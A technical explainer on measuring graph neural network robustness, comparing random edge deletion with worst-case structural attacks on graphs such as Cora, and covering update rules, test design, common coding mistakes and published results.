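# Random edge deletion and adversarial attack as tests of graph neural networks

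## Graph neural networks and the two kinds of test

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data points that have links between them. It uses a description of every point and a record of which points are linked to predict something about each point. People use GNNs to recommend products, forecast traffic, flag fraudulent payments and estimate the properties of molecules. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys their use in twelve fields.

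The record of links in a graph is rarely perfect. Two friends may never connect on the platform that holds the data, or a fraudster may make a few innocent-looking payments to blur the pattern. Anyone who relies on a GNN therefore has reason to ask how much its predictions depend on links that may be missing or false. One test deletes links at random and records how far accuracy falls. Another searches for the link changes that do the most harm. Both results are called "robustness", but the first measures average accuracy and the second measures worst-case accuracy, so doing well on one test does not guarantee doing well on the other.

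### Graphs, with Cora as the example

The data points in a graph are called *nodes*, and the links between them are called *edges*. A standard example is Cora, a citation network in which each node is a research paper and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version of Cora with 2,708 papers and 5,429 edges. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of each citation and treat every edge as running both ways.

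The *degree* of a node is the number of edges that touch it. Every edge touches two papers, so the average degree in Cora is about four. The *adjacency matrix* $A$ stores the edges as a table with one row and one column per node. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise. Edges here run both ways, so each one fills two entries, $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$, and deleting it sets both to 0.

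Every paper also has *node features*, a list of 1,433 numbers that shows which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in it. These lists are the rows of the feature matrix $X$. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. *Node classification* is the task of predicting the classes of some nodes from the known classes of others. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and measure accuracy on 1,000 others. The test papers are already in the graph during training, along with their words and citations, and only their labels are hidden. Bahi calls this setting transductive, as opposed to the inductive setting, where the model is applied to new nodes or whole new graphs after training.

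Cora and Cora-ML are different graphs despite their similar names, and results on them are not interchangeable. *Predict then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) uses Cora-ML, which has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. Deleting a tenth of the edges removes about 543 from Cora and about 798 from Cora-ML, where the average paper also has more neighbours to begin with.

### Message passing

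Nearly all GNNs in common use work by *message passing*. Each node holds a vector, which starts out as its features. In every layer of the network, each node collects the vectors of its neighbours, reduces them to a single vector, and combines that with its own to get a new one. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ in a general form:

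$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $a_v^{(k)}$ is a summary of the neighbours' vectors. The AGGREGATE step, called *aggregation*, must give the same result whatever order the neighbours are listed in, because they have no particular order. Sums, averages and maxima all meet this requirement. After the last layer, a classifier turns each node's vector into a predicted class.

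The edges enter this computation only through $N(v)$ and quantities derived from it, such as degrees. Deleting edges therefore shortens the lists of neighbors that the network aggregates over, and any change in the network's output comes from how the shorter lists affect the aggregation.

After one layer, a paper's vector contains information from the papers it shares an edge with, and after two layers, from their neighbours as well. In general, $k$ layers carry information up to $k$ *hops*, or steps along edges. Kipf and Welling got their best results on Cora and two similar citation graphs with two or three layers.

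### Four update rules

A small example shows how the rules differ. Node $v$ has the single number 1 as its vector. Its three neighbours have the numbers 2, 4 and 6, and degrees 1, 3 and 8 respectively.

The **graph convolutional network** (GCN) is the model Kipf and Welling introduced. Written for one node, its rule is

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

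where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that layer $l$ learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The node counts as its own neighbour, which is where the "+1" comes from. The same rule for all nodes at once is $H^{(l+1)} = \sigma(\hat{A} H^{(l)} W^{(l)})$, where $H^{(l)}$ stacks the node vectors and $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with the self-links added and every entry divided by the square root above.

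In the example, the GCN gives $v$ a weight of 1/4 and its neighbours weights of about 0.35, 0.25 and 0.17, so the weighted sum is 2.96 before the learned weights and $\sigma$ apply. The neighbour with eight edges has less than half the weight of the neighbour with one. The exact weight on an edge depends on the degrees of the nodes at both ends, so when Xu and colleagues write the GCN as a plain average over the node and its neighbours, they are giving a close approximation.

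**GraphSAGE with mean aggregation** comes from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, who wanted a model that could handle nodes it had not met in training. It averages the neighbours and keeps the node's own vector separate:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W^{(k)} \cdot \text{CONCAT}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\; \text{MEAN}\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

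CONCAT places the two vectors end to end, so the weight matrix $W^{(k)}$ can weight a paper's own words differently from its neighbours' words. In the example, the layer receives the pair (1, 4). GraphSAGE then rescales each vector to length one. To limit computation on large graphs, Hamilton and colleagues sample a fixed number of neighbours at random instead of using them all. They sample 25 in one layer and 10 in the other, with a new draw for each layer.

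Code called GraphSAGE does not always follow this rule. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses all neighbours and includes the node itself in the average, which in the example gives 13/4, or 3.25. Hamilton and colleagues list that formula too, as their variant of the GCN, and report that keeping the node's own vector separate improved performance significantly. The difference matters for a deletion test because when a paper in the graph loses all its edges, the GCN variant still has the paper's own vector to average, but the formula that keeps that vector separate has to average an empty list, and the programmer must decide what value that gives.

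The **Graph Isomorphism Network** (GIN), from Xu and colleagues, adds instead of averaging:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that does not take edges as input, and $\epsilon^{(k)}$ is a number that sets how much extra weight the node's own value gets. Training can fit $\epsilon$, or the designer can fix it at zero, in which case the MLP in the example receives 1 + 12 = 13. *Alleviating Limited Effectiveness and Multi-Class Collapse in Deep Graph-level Clustering* (2026) still uses this rule, changing only the symbol for $\epsilon$.

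Xu and colleagues chose the sum because an average discards the number of neighbours. Suppose one paper has two neighbours on databases and one on theory, another has four on databases and two on theory, and neighbours on the same subject have identical vectors. The averages are equal, but the second paper's sum is twice the first's. In one of their experiments, the task was to sort whole Reddit discussion graphs into two classes, and every node had the same features. GIN with $\epsilon$ fixed at zero reached 92.4% accuracy, while the versions with averaging got 50.0%, which is chance level. Cora's papers, by contrast, have rich and varied features, and Xu and colleagues expect averaging to work well there. But a sum still carries a node's degree into its vector, and deletion lowers degrees, so deletion can affect sum and mean aggregation differently.

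**APPNP**, short for approximate personalized propagation of neural predictions, separates the learning from the spreading. Klicpera and colleagues first run an MLP $f_\theta$ on each node's features alone, which gives a preliminary prediction $H$ for every node. Then they spread these predictions along the edges:

$$Z^{(0)} = H = f_\theta(X), \qquad Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A} Z^{(k)} + \alpha H$$

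$\hat{A}$ is the same matrix as in the GCN. After $K$ steps, a softmax function turns the scores into class probabilities. The number $\alpha$ is the weight given to a node's own preliminary prediction at every step. Adding this prediction back is called *teleportation*, a term from PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages. In personalized PageRank, a walker moves at random from node to node and, with probability $\alpha$ at each step, jumps back to where it started. If the numbers in the example are preliminary predictions and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first step gives 0.9 × 2.96 + 0.1 × 1, or about 2.76.

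Klicpera and colleagues mostly set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 10$. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) points out that the spreading has no learned parameters, so ten steps need no more parameters than one step. Walks of zero, one and two steps get weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, about 27% of the total, and walks of three to ten steps get the other 73%. Many of those longer walks double back, so distant papers contribute less than 73%, but APPNP still draws on a much wider area than a two-layer GCN does.

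### The feature-only baseline and homophily

The performance a graph neural network can lose without its edges depends on how much those edges contributed. Comparing the network with a *feature-only baseline*, an MLP trained on the node features without any edges, measures that contribution. Kipf and Welling ran this baseline alongside their GCN on three citation graphs.

| Graph | Feature-only MLP | GCN | Gain from edges (points) |
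|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55.1% | 81.5% | 26.4 |
| Citeseer | 46.5% | 70.3% | 23.8 |
| Pubmed | 71.4% | 79.0% | 7.6 |

The comparison is unusually clean because a GCN on a graph with no edges is an MLP. With no edges, $\hat{A}$ becomes the identity matrix and drops out of the formula. A GCN trained from scratch on Pubmed with every edge deleted should score about 7.6 points lower than one trained with the edges. Reporting this small loss as the GCN's robustness would be a mistake, since it mostly reflects how well the words in Pubmed predict the classes by themselves.

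A graph neural network can score below the MLP baseline. If the edges are removed after training, its weights are still fitted to features combined across neighbouring papers, and they may do worse on each paper's own features than an MLP would. False edges can also mislead a network in a way that missing edges cannot.

Edges help on Cora because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. This tendency of linked nodes to share a label is called *homophily*, and a simple measure of it is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. When homophily is strong, mixing in the neighbours' vectors moves a paper's vector towards the typical vector of its class, which helps a lot if the paper's own words are ambiguous. Kipf and Welling note that earlier methods built the assumption that linked nodes share a label into their training objective, and they object that an edge need not mean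 similarity. *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) runs its experiments on Citeseer, which is homophilous, and Cornell, a graph of university web pages whose links mostly join pages of different classes. Deleting edges from a graph like Cornell may not hurt, because an edge to a page of another class may already have been harmful.

### Two tests, two quantities

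Let $G$ be the intact graph, $f_\theta$ a trained network with weights $\theta$, and $\text{acc}(f_\theta, G)$ the share of test nodes it labels correctly.

Random edge deletion removes each edge independently with a fixed probability $p$, or else removes a fixed share of the edges, chosen uniformly. Call the set of deleted edges $S$. The average-case test asks for

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}(p) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\text{acc}(f_\theta, G \setminus S)\big]$$

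which is the mean accuracy over all the graphs that the deletion could produce. Nobody computes this exactly, but it's easy to estimate: draw a few dozen deletions, measure the accuracy on each and average. If single draws vary with a standard deviation of one point, 25 draws pin the mean down to a standard error of 0.2. The two ways of deleting differ a little. On Cora with $p = 0.1$, independent deletion removes 543 edges on average, but the number varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 22, while a fixed share removes the same number every time.

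A structural attack is a change to a graph's edges that someone has chosen to make a model fail, and its *budget* $\Delta$ is the largest number of edges it may change. The worst-case test asks for

$$\text{Acc}_{\min}(\Delta) = \min_{G' \in \Phi_\Delta(G)} \text{acc}(f_\theta, G')$$

where $\Phi_\Delta(G)$ is the set of all graphs within the budget, as in *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023). *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) sets the same kind of goal, with an attacker who knows the model completely and tries to push down the overall score across all nodes. No probabilities appear in this definition. A single disastrous graph settles the value, however unlikely it would be to arise by accident.

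The minimum accuracy is far harder to estimate than the average. There are about 6 × 10³⁰ ways to delete just ten edges from Cora, too many to check, so attack algorithms search for a graph that gives low accuracy. The accuracy they reach is an upper bound on the true minimum. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) uses the strongest attacks available for this reason, since a weak attack leaves the bound loose and makes the network look more robust than it is. An average-case estimate doesn't have this bias, and more draws make it more precise.

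Most attacks may also add edges. They use edge *flips*, which delete an existing edge or insert a missing one. This makes the search much larger, because Cora has 5,429 edges to delete but more than 3.6 million pairs of papers that an attacker could join. Random deletion and an attack with flips therefore differ both in how the changes are chosen and in which changes are allowed. To isolate the effect of how they are chosen, a tester has to restrict the attack to deletions. With that restriction, and with exactly $\Delta$ edges deleted at random, the average cannot fall below the true minimum, because the attacker could have picked any of the randomly drawn graphs.

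Some definitions of robustness fall between the random and worst-case ones. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024), which deals mainly with changes to node features, defines robustness by how likely a model is to fail somewhere in a neighbourhood around the true input. This definition includes the worst case as a special case.

Both quantities also depend on when the graph changes. Test-time corruption changes the graph after training, with the weights fixed, and is called *evasion* when an attacker does it. Training-time corruption changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the changed graph, and is called *poisoning* when an attacker does it.

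### Random failure and targeted attack in network science

Researchers were comparing random failures with deliberate attacks on networks before GNNs existed. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two artificial networks of 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, all nodes had roughly the same number of links. The other was *scale-free*, meaning that most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had a great many, much as on the World Wide Web. They removed nodes and tracked the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Removing 5% of the nodes at random left this length unchanged in the scale-free network, because a random pick nearly always hits a node that few paths run through. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the network with evenly spread links, the choice of nodes made no substantial difference. A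 map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved like the scale-free model. Removing 2.5% of its nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, describes even earlier work on deleting edges, in papers on network reliability from 1956.

This result mostly doesn't carry over to GNNs, because Albert and colleagues measured whether a network stays connected, while the tests here measure whether predictions stay right. A citation graph can break into hundreds of pieces and predictions can still be right if every paper keeps a neighbour or two from its own field. Predictions can also fail in a graph that stays in one piece, if the papers with ambiguous words lose the citations that indicated their subject.

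The other reason is that a two-layer network uses the features of papers at most two steps away, while the average shortest path between two papers in Cora-ML is 5.27 steps. If deletion doubles the distance between two papers that were already five steps apart, that change does not affect the prediction for either one. Only nearby damage affects a prediction, although in a GCN "nearby" extends slightly beyond two steps, because the weight on a paper two steps away depends on that paper's degree, which includes its edges to papers three steps away. APPNP with ten steps is more exposed to the loss of long paths, at least in principle. Hubs, the weak point of a scale-free network, are not necessarily the weak point of a classifier, since the GCN's weights already shrink the contribution of any neighbour with many edges.

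### What a tester has to settle

Two people can run "an edge-deletion test" on the same network and the same data and get very different numbers, without either making a mistake. Before the first run, the tester has to answer these questions:

- Is the worry accident or malice? Random gaps in the data call for the average, and an opponent who can edit the graph calls for the minimum.
- Which changes count? The test may allow deletions only, or insertions too. An undirected edge fills two entries of the adjacency matrix, so a script that counts entries instead of edges gets the budget wrong by a factor of two.
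- How many edges, and as a share of what? Ten edges are nothing to Cora as a whole and everything to a single paper with four.
- Does the graph change before training or after it?
- What exactly is the aggregation rule in the code, and what does it return for a node with no neighbours left?
- What does a feature-only baseline score on the same split of the data?
- How large is the noise? Kipf and Welling's GCN scored 81.5% on the usual split of Cora and 80.1% on average over ten random splits, so a drop of one point may have nothing to do with edges.
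- Do the edges that the test removes resemble the ones that are missing or wrong in the data the network will face?

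## Choosing what to delete and how much

A random deletion test starts from a list of edges and a rate $p$. It either deletes each edge independently with probability $p$ or deletes exactly that share of the edges. The choice hardly matters on a graph as large as Cora, but it matters more on a small one. If a molecule has 20 bonds and $p = 0.1$, independent deletion has a 12% chance of removing none of them, so removing exactly two makes a steadier test. The `dropout_edge` function in *torch_geometric.utils*, part of the popular GNN library PyTorch Geometric, deletes edges independently. *DropEdge* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2019) removes an exact share, as a training technique.

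### Directions and self-loops

GNN libraries usually store an undirected edge as two directed ones, $u$ to $v$ and $v$ to $u$. By default, `dropout_edge` decides whether to drop each direction separately. At $p = 0.5$, a quarter of the linked pairs then lose both directions, a quarter keep both, and half keep only one. Each node still loses half of its incoming messages on average, so the accuracy looks plausible even though the test ran on a partly directed graph instead of the intended undirected one. Setting `force_undirected=True` keeps or drops both directions together.

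Published edge counts also mix the two conventions. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) lists Cora with 10,556 edges, which is 5,278 pairs counted twice. That is 151 fewer than Kipf and Welling's 5,429, probably because the larger figure contains duplicates. A tester should report the number of distinct pairs before and after each deletion.

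The self-links that a GCN adds are part of the model, not the data, so deletion should not remove them. The easy way to ensure this is to delete edges first and add self-links afterwards. PyTorch Geometric's GCN layer follows this order by default because it adds self-links each time it processes a graph. An isolated paper, one with no links to other papers, then keeps its own word features with weight 1. If the tester switches self-links off, the layer outputs only the bias for an isolated paper. The bias is a learned constant that is the same for every node, so all isolated papers get the same predicted class.

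DGL, another GNN library, leaves this step to the user. According to its documentation, nodes with no incoming edges get invalid output from its GCN layer. The layer raises an error when it finds such nodes, unless the user sets `allow_zero_in_degree`. Setting this option just to silence the error is a bad idea in a deletion test, because deleting edges produces such nodes.

### Recomputing what depends on the edges

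A GCN's weights depend on node degrees, which change when edges are deleted, so a tester should recompute the weights after every deletion, as Rong and colleagues do. In the earlier example, the GCN's weighted sum for node $v$ was 2.96. If $v$ loses its edge to the third neighbour, whose value is 6, the recomputed weights on $v$ and its two remaining neighbours are 0.33, 0.41 and 0.29, and the sum is 2.30. With the old weights, the sum is only 1.96. The recomputed weights add up to about 1.03, close to the intact total of 1.02. The old weights still count the deleted edge in the degrees and add up to only 0.85, so the whole vector shrinks in addition to losing the neighbour's contribution.

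The same goes for node features computed from the graph, such as degree or PageRank score. If these stay unchanged in $X$, they leak information about the deleted edges. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) avoids the leak by removing 25% and 50% of the edges from transaction graphs and recomputing all such features, with the rest of the set-up unchanged. Features based on proximity between nodes lost their usefulness fastest and features based on communities more gradually, while GNN-based features still beat a baseline that used no graph.

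### Allowing disconnection

Some researchers require the graph to stay connected. Goel and colleagues, who study community detection and consider connectivity essential for it, pick between 10% and 70% of the nodes at random, remove the edges attached to them, and discard the result if the graph is disconnected. (Removing all of a node's edges already disconnects it, so the check presumably applies to the other nodes.) Node classification doesn't require a connected graph, since a GCN with self-links can classify a paper with no citation links from its words.

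On a sparse graph, discarding and redrawing soon becomes impractical anyway. If 100 nodes have a single edge each, and no two of them share one, the chance that all of them keep it at $p = 0.1$ is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The alternative is to protect some edges. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) spare the last edge of every node. But this protects the nodes that deletion hurts most. Requiring full connectivity also limits the deletion rate, because a connected graph with $n$ nodes needs at least $n - 1$ edges. The largest connected component of Cora has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges, so at most 51% of its edges can be deleted. Unless the application guarantees a connected graph, the better default is to let the graph become disconnected and count its components.

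### How many draws, and how many trained networks

Accuracy after deletion varies for two reasons: different edges disappear in each draw, and networks trained from different random seeds have different weights. More draws don't reduce the second kind of variation. If $S$ trained networks all face the same $D$ damaged graphs, the standard error of the mean accuracy is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{draw}}^2}{D}}$$

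where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{draw}}$ are the standard deviations from each source. (The formula leaves out any tendency of particular networks to suffer from particular deletions.) Say they are 1.0 and 0.3 points. One network and 100 draws give a standard error of 1.0, while ten networks and ten draws give 0.33 for the same 100 evaluations. The 100 draws do pin down the accuracy of that one network, which is all that matters if it is the network going into service. They say little about GCNs in general.

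Papers often report a single spread in accuracy, without separating variation due to training from variation due to the choice of deleted edges. For example, *Graph Hopfield Networks* (Rao, Wa and Athavale, 2026) reports 89.1 ± 0.5% over ten seeds for a GCN with half the edges removed, but a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.5 comes from the choice of edges. To separate the two sources, the tester can arrange the accuracies in a grid, with one row per trained network and one column per damaged graph. The spread of the row averages reflects training, and the spread of the column averages reflects the deletions. Ten rows and 20 columns are a reasonable start. If the tester deletes the edges before training, every cell needs its own training run, so a smaller grid may be necessary.

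Every architecture should be tested on the same damaged graphs, and each network's accuracy loss should be measured from its own accuracy on the intact graph. Both practices make comparisons more precise with no extra work. A network that happened to train badly has lower accuracy both before and after the damage, so taking the difference removes much of the effect of the poor training.

### The same rate is a different dose on different graphs

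Rao and colleagues ran their deletion test on Amazon Photo, a graph whose edges join products that customers buy together. Counting each edge in both directions, Photo has 238,000 edges and Cora has 10,600. The average product in Photo has about 31 neighbours, while the average paper in Cora has about four. With half of Photo's edges deleted, the average product still has about 15 neighbours, nearly four times as many as a paper in the intact Cora.

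The difference is starkest for nodes that lose everything. Under independent deletion, a node of degree $d$ loses all its neighbours with probability $p^d$.

| Degree | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 25% | 81% |
| 4 (near Cora's mean) | 0.01% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 66% |
| 8 | almost 0 | 0.007% | 0.4% | 43% |
| 31 (near Photo's mean) | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 3.8% |

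At $p = 0.5$, the chance that a node of degree 31 loses all its edges is about 5 in 10 billion. The tester would have to delete 91% of the edges to raise that chance to 6.3%, the same as for a node of degree 4 at $p = 0.5$. A degradation curve that stops at 50% deletion may therefore cover most of the interesting range on a citation graph but almost none of it on a dense graph.

To estimate how many nodes deletion will isolate, the tester needs the degree of every node, not just the mean. The expected number of isolated nodes is $\sum_v p^{d_v}$, and nodes of low degree contribute most of that sum. If every node has degree 4, deletion at $p = 0.5$ isolates 6.3% of them on average. If half the nodes have degree 1 and half have degree 7, the mean is still 4, but deletion isolates 25%.

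Measured losses fit this picture, but a small loss can also mean that the model gained little from the edges to begin with. When Rao and colleagues removed half of Photo's edges, their GCN fell only from 89.7% to 89.1%. Their feature-only baseline scored 88.5%, so the edges had added just 1.2 points, and the GCN may have lost half of that gain. Their GraphSAGE better illustrates the benefit of a dense graph, because it started at 93.9%, 5.4 points above the baseline, and lost only 0.9 points. On Citeseer, where the average degree is below three, *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* reports 57.0% for a GCN after random removal of half the edges. Kipf and Welling's GCN scored 70.3% on the intact graph, but the 13-point gap is only a rough guide because the two numbers come from different studies.

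A report of a deletion test should give the number of isolated nodes at each deletion rate, and accuracy by node degree. A 3-point drop in overall accuracy can mean that every node became slightly harder to classify, or that accuracy fell 30 points on a tenth of the nodes and stayed the same on the rest. The bins should use each node's degree in the intact graph, because otherwise nodes move between bins as the deletion rate rises, and each point on a bin's accuracy curve describes a different set of nodes. Bins also shouldn't be too narrow, because with 100 test nodes in a bin and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error from the choice of test nodes alone is 4 points.

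### Deleting nodes instead of edges

When whole records are missing, deleting nodes is the natural test. If the tester removes each node with probability $q$, along with all its edges, a surviving node loses each neighbour with probability $q$, as it would under edge deletion at $p = q$. But an edge survives only if both its ends do, which happens with probability $(1-q)^2$.

Node deletion at $q = 0.3$ keeps 49% of the edges on average. On Cora, that leaves about 1,896 papers and 2,660 edges. Edge deletion at $p = 0.3$ keeps all 2,708 papers and about 3,800 edges. The average degree is about 2.8 in both graphs, even though node deletion removes more edges, because it also removes papers. Matching the tests by the share of edges lost would pair $q = 0.3$ with $p = 0.51$, but edge deletion at that rate leaves an average degree of only 2.0.

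Edge deletion and node deletion start to differ at two hops in what a surviving node can reach. Suppose $v$ survives and has two neighbours that both link to another paper $w$. Under edge deletion at 0.3, each of the two routes to $w$ survives with probability 0.49, independently of the other, so $v$ can still reach $w$ with probability $1 - 0.51^2$, or 74%. Under node deletion at the same rate, losing $w$ breaks both routes, and the probability falls to $0.7 \times (1 - 0.3^2)$, or 64%. Node deletion also clusters losses across the graph, since removing a hub with 100 neighbours takes an edge from each of them. Its results therefore tend to vary more between draws, so the tester needs more of them.

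Node deletion also removes the features of the deleted papers and changes which papers count towards the score. Of Cora's 1,000 test papers, about 700 remain at $q = 0.3$, a different 700 in each draw. The fair comparison is with accuracy on those same papers in the intact graph. PyTorch Geometric's `dropout_node` removes the edges of the dropped nodes and returns a list of the nodes it kept, but leaves the feature matrix unchanged. Unless the tester applies that list, the dropped papers stay in the test as isolated nodes and make up about 30% of the papers scored.

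Papers name these operations inconsistently. Rong and colleagues use "DropNode" for methods that sample nodes and drop the edges of the rest. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *DropMessage*, use the same word for setting a node's features to zero while keeping its edges. *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs* (2026) calls that second operation "node masking" and runs it alongside edge deletion, both at rates up to 0.5. Zeroing a node's features and deleting its edges have different effects. If a node averages neighbours with the values 2, 4 and 6, deleting the edge to the last gives an average of 3, while zeroing its value gives 2, because the zeroed neighbour still counts in the average.

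### Local, community and global noise

Zhang and Pei (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Robust Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noises*, designed three alternatives to uniform deletion and tested them on eight models, using Cora and Citeseer. They changed the graph before training, at ratios from 0.05 to 0.8, and ran each experiment six times.

For *local* noise, they start with the nodes of highest degree and delete random edges from each until its degree falls to a threshold. The ratio sets how many nodes lose edges this way. For *community* noise, they use the standard Louvain algorithm to split the graph into densely connected groups, and treat edges within groups and edges between groups separately. For *global* noise, they group nodes by structural role, such as being a bridge between regions, so members of one group can be anywhere in the graph.

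Among the types of deletion, local noise did the least damage overall and global noise did the most. The result for local noise makes sense because the best-connected nodes can lose some edges and still have many left. The differences were small for a plain GCN on Cora. At a ratio of 0.1, its accuracy was 78% under local noise, 74% under community noise and 75% under global noise. At 0.8, it was 72%, 71% and 71%.

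These curves are suspiciously flat. Under community noise, the GCN scored 72% at a ratio of 0.4 and 71% at 0.8. If 80% of the edges had been removed, 41% of papers with four citations would have had none left, and accuracy should have fallen well towards the feature-only level, which is 55% in Kipf and Welling's experiments and 60% in Rao and colleagues'. The ratio probably doesn't equal the share of edges removed. With local noise it clearly doesn't, because once every node above the threshold has lost its surplus edges, a higher ratio changes nothing. Without the number of deleted edges, nobody can compare these results with those of a uniform test at the same share of edges deleted.

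Zhang and Pei replaced edges as well as removing them, and the effect depended heavily on how the replacements were chosen. At a ratio of 0.5, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell to 17% under local noise but only to 73% under community noise. Community noise replaces an edge within a group with another edge in the same group. Papers in the same group tend to share a subject, so the false edges are mostly harmless.

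In Zhang and Pei's tests, GraphSAGE scored between 79% and 85% on Cora under every kind of deletion, but only 42% to 47% on Citeseer, even at the lowest ratio. They point to isolated nodes, which Citeseer has and their version of Cora lacks. But Rao and colleagues got 70.5% from GraphSAGE on the intact Citeseer, so isolated nodes alone don't make the method fail. A more likely cause is a software problem in how the code Zhang and Pei used handles an empty list of neighbours.

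### Errors that look like findings

Leaving caching on during a test makes edge deletion appear harmless. The GCN layer in PyTorch Geometric (*torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*) has an option called `cached`, which makes the layer compute the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ the first time it runs and reuse it from then on. According to the PyTorch Geometric source code, the layer then ignores any new list of edges. A tester who trains on the intact graph, deletes 90% of the edges and runs the network again gets the same predictions as before. The APPNP layer (*torch_geometric.nn.conv.APPNP*) has the same option.

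The documentation for both layers restricts caching to transductive learning, but this still allows it on Cora, a standard transductive dataset. Caching is off by default, but a benchmark GCN in Debian's copy of the library turns it on in both of its layers, and people copy benchmark code. Building the network with `cached=False` avoids the problem. Calling `reset_parameters` on the GCN layer also clears the stored matrix, but it erases the trained weights too.

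Other mistakes leave recognisable traces too:

| Mistake | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Calling `dropout_edge` with `training=False`, often by passing on the model's own training flag | Accuracy and edge count both stay the same at every rate |
| Using APPNP's built-in `dropout` setting to delete edges at test time | No effect, because it acts only during training |
| Deleting directions separately, then calling `to_undirected` to repair the graph | Only $p^2$ of the pairs disappear, so 25% at $p = 0.5$ |
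| Deleting from the previous damaged graph instead of the intact one | The curve falls too fast; after steps of 0.1 to 0.5, 85% of the edges are gone |
| Counting isolated nodes without giving `num_nodes` | The count is too low, because the library infers the number of nodes from the highest one that still has an edge |
| Dropping isolated nodes before scoring | Accuracy can rise with the deletion rate |
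| Resetting the random seed before every draw | The spread over draws is exactly zero |

Two runs before the real test catch most mistakes in the deletion code. With no edges deleted ($p = 0$), the code must reproduce the intact accuracy exactly. With every edge deleted ($p = 1$), a GCN must give the same outputs as an MLP with the same weights. If the accuracy at $p = 1$ exactly equals the intact accuracy, the network is almost certainly still using the old edges.

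## Deleting edges before, during or after training

If a GCN scores 80% on Cora with half the edges deleted, the meaning of that score depends on whether the edges were deleted before or after training. Deleting edges after training tests how well a model trained on the intact graph performs when some edges are missing. Deleting them before training shows how much the edges add to what a network can learn. The DropEdge technique deletes a new random set of edges at every training step, which tests whether training with missing edges improves a network.

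| Edges deleted | Graph that the weights are fitted to | Graph used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Intact | Damaged |
| Before training | Damaged | The same damaged graph |
| During training (DropEdge) | A newly damaged graph at every step | Usually the intact graph |

Scoring on the intact graph measures only the ordinary accuracy of a network trained with DropEdge. A tester has to delete edges again after training to find out whether DropEdge makes the network robust.

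### After training: a loss the model never saw

In *Aggregation Buffer*, Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer GCNs on 12 graphs, then deleted 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the edges without changing the weights. They averaged ten runs and also trained an MLP on each graph. Five of the graphs show the range of outcomes. Arxiv is a citation graph of 169,343 papers, CS links computer scientists who have coauthored papers, and Actor links film actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page.

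| Graph | Intact | 25% deleted | 50% | 75% | All | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.4% | 81.9% | 79.6% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Amazon Photo | 92.2% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Arxiv | 71.8% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 62.8% | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| CS | 91.9% | 91.4% | 90.8% | 89.9% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Actor | 30.2% | 30.7% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 34.9% |

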